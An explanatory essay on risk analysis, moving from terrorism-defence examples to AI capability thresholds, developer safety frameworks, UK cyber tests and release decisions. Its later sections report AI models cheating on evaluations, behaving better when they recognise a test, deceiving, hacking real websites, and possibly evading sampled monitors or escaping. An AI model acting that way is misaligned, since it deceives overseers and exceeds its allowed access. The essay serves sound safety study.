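A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose the easier port, so the defender should protect it heavily. If the prediction is correct, this is the best choice. It saves an expected 540,000 lives (60 percent of 900,000), while protecting both ports lightly would save 480,000.

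Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on the easier port would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker tries the harder port, with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance of a successful attack on the harder port is therefore 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent.

Heavy protection of the easier port still saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives, because it does nothing for the other port. Light protection of both saves 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.12 × 800,000, or 576,000. Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives, although the defender's estimates of how easy the ports are to attack haven't changed.

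The attacker might instead be able to research both ports and prefer the harder one if both attacks would work. The probability of an attack is then 30 percent for the harder port and 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6) for the easier one. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, neither attack would work, so the attacker does not strike.

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out therefore has an uncertainty set of three pairs of probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which applies the maximin rule to the expected losses across the set. The table extends their calculation to all three cases.

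| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't research | If the attacker can research the easier port | If the attacker can research both | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder port heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Easier port heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Both ports lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The robust choice is to protect both ports lightly, but if the attacker can't do any research, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting the easier port heavily. Brown and Cox also note that research matters only if it could change which port the attacker chooses. If it could move the easier port's 60 percent only to 40 or 80 percent, and the harder port's 30 percent only to 25 or 35 percent, the attacker would choose the easier port whatever the result, and the defender should protect that port heavily.

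By their numbers, the chance of a successful attack is 72 percent when the attacker can research both ports, compared with 60 percent when the attacker can't research either. Attempts are rarer when the attacker can research both, but they always succeed. This doesn't fit their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest in that case, which they reach because only then might there be no attack at all.

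The defence could also change the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker can't do research but can see the defences, and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects the easier port heavily, the expected deaths are 60,000 from an attack there and 300,000 from an attack on the other port, so the attacker attacks the other port instead. If the defender protects both lightly, the attacker's best option is the easier port, with 120,000 expected deaths.

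### How sure the defender must be

Brown and Cox do not calculate how confident the defender would have to be to put everything into one port. That threshold follows from their loss figures. Let *q* be the probability that a successful attack, if there is one, falls on the port that the defender has protected heavily. The expected number of deaths, in millions, is then

0.1q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q

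With both ports lightly protected, it is 0.2 whichever port is attacked. Concentrating is better only when 1 − 0.9*q* is less than 0.2, so *q* must be more than 8/9, or about 89 percent.

When the attacker can't research either port, every successful attack falls on the easier one, so *q* is 1 and the defender should concentrate. When the attacker can research the easier port, *q* is 0.6/0.72, or about 83 percent, which is below the threshold. When the attacker can research both, *q* is 58 percent.

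For this calculation, the defender needs to know only whether a successful attack is more than eight times as likely at one port as at the other, not the yearly chance of an attack. An expert who could not estimate that yearly chance might still be able to say that odds of eight to one are too high.

The threshold depends on how much protection the defender loses by splitting the budget. If light protection cut deaths only to 550,000, half the reduction that heavy protection achieves, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the defender should protect whichever port is more likely to suffer a successful attack.

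### When past attacks mislead

A defender with plenty of data can still get relative likelihoods wrong. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 past attacks of two types, X and Y. Type X succeeded 46 percent of the time and type Y 11 percent, so an analyst would advise the defender to guard against X.

The attackers know something that the analyst doesn't, which is that some of them are elite and others are ordinary.

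| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Both groups succeed nearly twice as often with type Y as with type X. Y looks harder in the combined figures only because ordinary attackers made almost all the Y attempts. If stronger defences against X pushed everyone to Y, and each group kept its success rate with Y, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29 percent to about 49 percent.

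The example is extreme, and the 91 percent is based on 11 attempts, too few to rely on in practice. But it shows that a record of who attacked what, and how often they succeeded, may not be enough to predict what will happen once the defences change. The defender also needs to know why the attackers chose those targets.

### The case for keeping probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities in analyzing terrorism risk. Both sides of this debate had already been involved with the 2006 assessment, which Steven Bennett managed at DHS and Gerald Brown helped review for the National Research Council. Ezell and colleagues consider expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, though they don't claim that one method is enough. They argue that every probability, whether it concerns terrorists,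 earthquakes or machines, depends on what the analyst currently knows.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt had set out much of the argument in a note that DHS attached to its 2008 response. They concede that the probability of an attack is by far the hardest part of the analysis, and that it changes when defences change. They propose estimating it for the present defences and then again for each proposed one. If airliners carried equipment against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, terrorists might be much less inclined to use such missiles, and the second estimate should reflect that. They also think experts can compare likelihoods more easily than state them. Few people could give the chance of a radioactive "dirty" bomb attack in the next ten years, but many would agree that it is higher than the chance of a nuclear weapon attack, which is much harder to carry out.

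Knowing that a dirty bomb is more likely than a nuclear attack isn't enough to divide a budget between them, because a nuclear attack would do far more damage. The planner needs at least a rough estimate of how many times more likely the dirty bomb is. If a nuclear attack would kill 1,000 times as many people and the same money could halve either risk, the planner has to judge whether a dirty bomb is more or less than 1,000 times as likely.

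Ezell replied to Brown and Cox in a letter that they had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't take into account what only the terrorists know. Making a new estimate for every possible defence doesn't remove this difficulty. In the example of the two ports, the defender might still not know whether the attacker had researched the easier port.

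They also disagreed about the experts' record. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell pointed to a US military forecasting project with targets of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that project, which found that a simple model could come close to those targets by assuming that the recent past would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict, which is what a government most needs to foresee.

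Ezell also objected that small invented examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox reply that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the claim that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences will reliably show where to spend, but refuting it doesn't show that the alternatives do better. The National Research Council observed in 2010 that nobody had yet developed full game-theoretic methods for problems of realistic complexity, and that the assumptions of simpler attacker-and-defender models were open to question.

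Robust optimisation also depends on probabilities. Brown and Cox built their three cases from the 30 and 60 percent chances of success, which they assumed both sides knew. Without some such limits on the probabilities, the rule can fail to give an answer. Suppose the defender has 100 equally large ports and enough money to protect two. The attacker might strike any of the other 98, so the largest expected loss is the same whichever two the defender protects. To choose between them, the defender has to judge that some ports are likelier targets than others.

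A planner who has to divide a budget between different risks still needs relative likelihoods, or an explicit rule for choosing without a single estimate of them. For example, suppose the evidence puts risk A's yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and risk B's anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. Halving A would then prevent between 0.5 and 50 expected deaths a year, and cutting B by 2 percent would prevent between 0.4 and 2. These ranges overlap, so neither project is better in every case. But the largest expected loss is 150 deaths a year with the project against A and 198 with the project against B, so the robust choice is to halve A. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, because a planner who picks A saves at worst 1.5 fewer expected lives a year than the other project would have, while a planner who picks B could save 49.6 fewer.

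## Capability thresholds and safeguard tests for AI models

AI developers can't rank their risks with much confidence because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. Leading developers instead rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards, or a halt, once the company judges that a model has reached them.

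### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

The company begins with a severity scenario, such as a few people with ordinary science degrees using a model to make a known biological weapon. It works out which ability those people would need the model to supply, perhaps expert guidance through the stages where beginners usually fail. Specialists then test whether the model can supply it. If it can, the company requires safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security to stop thieves from copying the model.

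The same method covers loss of control. A *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage the research meant to keep later models safe. The company would test whether the model could do this undetected and, if so, limit its access and monitor its work.

Suppose *a* groups attempt an attack each year, a share *b* of them get past the safeguards, and using the model raises a group's chance of success by *c*. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is

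a × b × c

If the tests show that *c* is zero, the model adds nothing to this total, whether 2 groups try each year or 200. If *c* is above zero, a rule adopted in advance commits the company to reducing *b*. This rule depends only on *c*, so nobody has to estimate *a* when a new model arrives.

The number of attempts still affects whether the safeguards are worth their cost, just as the likelihood of the earthquake affected whether the town's extra ambulances were. A company that commits to the safeguards beforehand has in effect judged that they are worth having at any plausible number of attempts.

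### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use this example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to ask whether developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models should have such limits too. An AI version might cap how much a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals doing a given amount of economic damage.

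They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. A limit fixed beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimating risks from AI is extremely hard. They therefore propose that companies

1. define risk thresholds,
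2. use them to help set capability thresholds, and
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

Turning a limit on risk into a capability test is difficult. Suppose a regulator says that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If 20 groups try each year and no safeguards stop them, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million. If only 2 groups try, the limit is 50 in a million, and safeguards that stop nine groups in ten would raise it to 500 in a million. No experiment could measure such a small rise, so the company has to test something it can measure, such as whether beginners who use the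 model can complete a stage they usually fail. The company then relies on that test in place of all these estimates.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took a similar position in its 2025 publications on thresholds. It treated capability thresholds as the practical basis for safety frameworks while the likelihood of severe harm remained hard to estimate.

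Since then, models have reached some of the thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so it strengthened its safeguards. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. While a model lacks an ability, its developer can argue that *c* is zero and say little about safeguards. Once the model has the ability, the argument for safety depends on *b*, which is harder to measure because attackers look for weak points.

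The tests of *c* are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Koessler and colleagues had expected better risk estimates to reduce reliance on capability thresholds, but so far it is the models' progress that has made the thresholds harder to apply.

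### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since 2023. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July and pairs each of four thresholds with an argument that Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to make.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What a developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
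| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of this kind |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Users backed by leading states and company insiders will not gain significant help towards catastrophic harm, and the AI is unlikely to cause it by itself |

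For automated research, Anthropic tests only AI research for now. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies effective computing power ninefold in a year, it would instead multiply it 81-fold. In its July revision, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps the overall pace steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

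The versions in force from October 2024 had a simpler structure. Anthropic paired each capability threshold with required safeguards and committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones. It had grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", which set out the controls more capable models would need.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself, such as keeping its filters and access controls for the first threshold at least as strong as they are now. The arguments in the last column of the table are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid.

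Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that developers face a collective action problem. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment as needed if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It promises the same if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It remains free to pause at other times.

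This argument has some merit, since a safeguard at one company doesn't reduce the risk from another company's model. But the old rule was easier for outsiders to check. They could ask whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the listed controls were in place, whereas now they have to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer an outside body to judge.

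### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither condition depends on how often anyone would use the model in this way.

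The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". For misuse, it defines them by how much a model would help in reference scenarios and whether that help would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt the misuse, so this definition includes a likelihood that OpenAI's leaves out. In practice, Google DeepMind, like the other companies, uses capability tests to detect when a model is approaching a level.

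| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Misuse scenarios | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Other scenarios | Sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | AI that improves itself | Automated AI research, misaligned AI |
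| Where likelihood appears | "Significantly more likely" | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | "Expected harm" in the definition of a level |

### Where likelihood returns

The differences in the table partly reflect judgements about which scenarios deserve a threshold. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities but has no cyberattack threshold among its four, while OpenAI has one and delayed a model because of it. A planner can't derive either company's list of thresholds from tests of a model, because the list is written before the tests are run.

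Anthropic also had to decide which attackers its safeguards should stop. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it applied to models that had reached its first weapons threshold. It did so partly on a judgement of likelihood, that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and so the risk they posed was small. METR, which evaluates AI models, criticises a different omission in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, arguing that Anthropic's case on automated research overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates it fully.

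Likelihood also affects how high a threshold should be. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat more closely. The wording matters for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-funded attackers but did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

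A reasonable argument for the higher threshold is that if most weapons programmes are stopped by the difficulty of recruiting a world-class specialist, a model that cannot replace one may cause few extra attacks. But the number of extra attacks also depends on how many well-funded teams are trying and how close they already are. If 50 teams need only a little help, a model that can provide it is dangerous even if it cannot replace a specialist.

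Testers can also get *c* wrong. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those that don't. If the company thought before the test that its new model had a 50 percent chance of having the ability, a clean result lowers that to 10 percent, and if it thought the chance was 5 percent, a clean result lowers that to about 0.6 percent.

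These are probabilities that a model has an ability, not event likelihoods. The event likelihood matters when the company decides whether a 10 percent chance that the model has the ability is low enough to skip the safeguards, because a missed ability would do far more harm if 200 groups were ready to use it than if 2 were.

The company can avoid the question by treating a threshold as reached whenever it can't rule that out, as OpenAI did in August. This reduces the risk of missing a model that needs safeguards, but it also imposes them on some models that don't. As tests become less able to show that a model lacks an ability, more models will count as having reached the threshold, and the rule will be less useful for identifying which ones need safeguards.

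Much of the evidence for ruling out an ability now comes from exercises in which people work with models. Reviewers at MCNAIR found that Anthropic relied mostly on such exercises, with experts and non-experts, to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. The models had failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the participants did not know how to draw it out.

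Anthropic's standard refers to likelihood in the phrase "significantly more likely." If 20 groups try each year to cause a catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a model raises each group's chance to three in a million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 17,000.

The chance has tripled, as it would have with 2 groups or 200. A developer can therefore estimate how many times more likely the harm has become without knowing how many groups are trying, as long as the model doesn't change that number. If easier success attracts 20 more groups, the chance is six times as high.

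But knowing that the chance has tripled doesn't settle whether the increase is significant. Someone who cares about proportions will say it is, while someone who cares about the total may think an extra 1 in 25,000 a year is tolerable. They can't resolve this without an estimate of the starting likelihood and a view on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold for this.

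### The UK test of a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated computer networks to test how far an AI model can carry an attack without human help. These severity scenarios can reveal what a model is able to do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

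AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Security specialists helped to design it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its defences. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

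On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

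GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 11 out of 11, the lower bound is 76 percent. That bound would fall to 66 percent if GPT-6 Astra also had one unfinished run and AISI counted it as a failure.

A capability threshold needs less evidence than this, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. It did not need to estimate how often criminals or governments will attack such networks to say so.

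Failures are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or computing power. In other tests, AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the ability it measures. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check that a success was genuine.

Another test of GPT-6 Astra gave more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result because the two tests relate to different conditions for OpenAI's Critical level, and a model has to meet only one of the two. Irregular's challenges test the discovery of unknown flaws in real products, which is closer to the first condition.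 Zero Energy is closer to the second, which is carrying out an attack from start to finish given only a broad goal.

How much the result shows about real attacks depends on the test conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations that AISI gave in its technical report. The table adds the direction in which each one probably matters.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
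|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off | Easier than for an ordinary user, but similar for someone who had got past the safeguards |
| Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions | Easier |
| Some standard Windows protections were off, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones | Easier |
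| The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old systems | Could be easier or harder |
| No human guided the models, and their software tools and budgets could have been better | Harder |

The runs provide no evidence about *b*, the share of attackers who would get past the safeguards, because the safeguards were off. They also provide no evidence about *a*, because AISI chose the attack and started it. They provide little evidence about how a model would fare against an alert security team, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

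The runs show that this network's automated defences were insufficient against these models. An organisation can use that result to test itself. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so staff who would notice and expel an intruder within 4 hours would have stopped even the fastest run. A company where nobody looks at alarms over a weekend would fail the same test, however unlikely an attack is. A faster model, or one that sets off no alarms, would need a separate test.

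The cost also matters for real attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and at that price 59 runs would cost about $9,900. If active defenders stopped 95 percent of attempts and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 59 runs. Attempts on a single network would not be independent, because defenders who noticed one would look for others. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for attacks on 59 different companies, and the attacker would probably get into at least one of them even if each company's defence were 95 percent reliable.

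### Testing the safeguards

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to show that *b* is low. This requires a sufficiency test of whether the developer's filters, access rules and security (the capacity) can withstand an attacker of specified skill (the load).

As the NRC does with its design basis threat, Anthropic has to describe the attacker. For novel weapons, it assumes a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. It recommends safeguards that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. This standard concerns how safeguards perform if such an attacker tries to get past them, so testers can examine it without knowing how many such programmes exist.

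As with the border detector, a percentage from random trials would be misleading, so testers have to search for weak points. Anthropic relies partly on skilled testers and on rewards for outsiders who report ways round its filters. One of its goals is for its own staff to become better at finding such methods than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. Success would suggest that those participants were unlikely to find much that the staff had missed.

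Showing that a model's safeguards are better than its predecessor's does not show that they are sufficient. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that the company retests the model against methods found earlier. Both checks help catch regressions. But if the old safeguards stopped half of all attempts and the new ones stop 90 percent, someone who makes ten independent attempts still has about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once.

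A pass also applies only to the configuration tested. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests. It checked that the new filter would still generally trigger on harmful ones, which the old filter's test results could not show.

### Eleven months without the filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for blocking biological weapons misuse had not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, the gap affected the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so staff could not find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

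Outside companies recruited and vetted these contractors, and many of the companies lacked screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's first weapons threshold. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got hired. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained credentials that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking filters.

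Anthropic later had an AI model check every message people sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 from the testing exercises. They found a handful of conversations with both possible harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

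The review is reassuring about what happened, but it could have missed concerning conversations. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 outside testing conversations, and 34 of those had been concerning, the sample would have missed them all about one time in 20. The review also depends on how well the AI model recognised dangerous conversations, including any written to look innocent.

Even with a perfect review, the gap would still be a failure of the sufficiency test. The contractors' behaviour is evidence of *a*, the number of people who tried to misuse this access. The test concerns what would have happened if a capable attacker had tried, and the blocking filters would have stopped nothing.

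A filter's average performance can hide a gap in its coverage, just as random loads hid the detector's weak case. A filter that checks 98 percent of traffic and stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests it checks will stop about 97 percent of dangerous requests if they are spread evenly across traffic. It will stop none from an attacker who finds the unchecked 2 percent and sends every request through it.

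More trials on the main product could not have revealed the problem, because the filter may have worked perfectly there. Testers would have had to list every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and send a harmless request designed to trigger the filter through each one. They would also have had to repeat this after any change to the settings and allow for routes missing from the list. Anthropic wrote that finding this gap led it to believe there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

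## Deciding whether to release an AI model

After testing a model and its safeguards, a company has to decide whether to release the model. It can set a standard in advance and hold back any model that fails. It can also estimate the risk that remains after all its precautions and ask whether the benefits justify that risk. Only the second approach needs a judgement of how likely a catastrophe is.

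### Holding back a model that fails a standard

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but had shelved it by late September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

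Suppose such a standard allows a model to deceive its user in no more than 10 of 10,000 test tasks, and a new model does so in 40. The company can hold the model back for failing the standard without estimating the chance that its deception would ever contribute to a disaster. The rate of 40 in 10,000 is a probability, but like conditional performance it is measured in a given situation and doesn't include the chance of that situation arising. The company may have considered the risk of disaster when deciding how strict to make the standard, but it doesn't have to repeat that judgement when a model fails.

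A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic trained an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores, and then studied how it behaved elsewhere. According to a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the experimental model cheated more often in a coding test, but it cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating. Without the special training, the model cheated about as often either way. A company that had run only the test presented as a check for cheating might have passed a model that would cheat in ordinary use.

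### Weighing the remaining risk against the benefit

Anthropic's policy requires a different kind of decision. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

Let *q*₁ be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the company releases a model, *q*₀ the chance if it does not, *L* the loss from the catastrophe and *B* the yearly benefit of the release. By the cost-benefit test for precautions, applied here to a release, the model should go out if

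B > (q₁ − q₀) × L

If the release is worth $10 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the release breaks even when it raises the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. A severity scenario can provide an estimate of the $20 trillion cost but not of the rise in probability, *q*₁ − *q*₀.

Anthropic's reports cover all its activities, including models it uses only internally. In August, the most capable of these was "Model 2", which the company did not plan to release. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it but does not remove the risk of misalignment, since the model still works on the company's code and research. Anthropic therefore reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally, and at first limited it to places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledged that such a review is much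 shorter than a normal one and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

### How Anthropic breaks down the risk of misalignment

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company treats misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behaviour after its precautions have done their work. That is an expected loss. The analysis concentrates on misalignment that nobody put into the model deliberately, and divides it into three types. The company already knows about some misalignment. Other misalignment might be unknown but *pervasive*, so that it would appear in a wide range of situations, or unknown and *context-dependent*, appearing in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type,

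risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that precautions don't stop

The company then argues for a verbal value for most of these quantities.

| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether precautions would stop catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
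| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic adds two claims about risks outside the table. The first is that the eight pathways to catastrophe it studied, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping to run on outside computers, are sufficient for the analysis. The second is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to hide harmful plans from the company's checks. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

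The middle column contains judgements about how likely events are. The last column covers performance under an assumed condition, so testers can examine it by assuming that a model is misaligned and asking whether staff would catch it. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would usually need several attempts, that monitoring would cover some of them, and that staff would notice at least one and act on it.

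One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25 percent sample of the potentially consequential steps that common coding agents take. If a model made ten independent attempts, this monitor alone would have a 94 percent chance of sampling at least one. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine ones. If it discarded half of the genuine alarms, the chance of catching at least one of the ten attempts would fall to 74 percent, and the chance of catching a single decisive attempt would be 12.5 percent. Other monitors would raise these figures, but a model that knew where coverage was thin could lower them. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

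Mowshowitz doubts that staff would notice. During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic unintentionally gave its models open internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. The company found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

The expected harm is also hard to judge, because sabotage by today's models would do most of its damage by making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of such a catastrophe by half or more. An increase of half would add 0.5 percentage points if that chance were 1 percent, but 0.005 points if it were 0.01 percent. The proportion alone doesn't show which starting chance is closer to the truth.

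### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment "very low but not negligible" in February. In April, it needed a rating between "very low" and "low" for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described the risk as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. By August the rating was "low".

Anthropic attributed the last change to the recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web reported that the company also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change. Their dispute became public because Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review the draft, and published the review, which mentioned the dispute. The review also criticised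 one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

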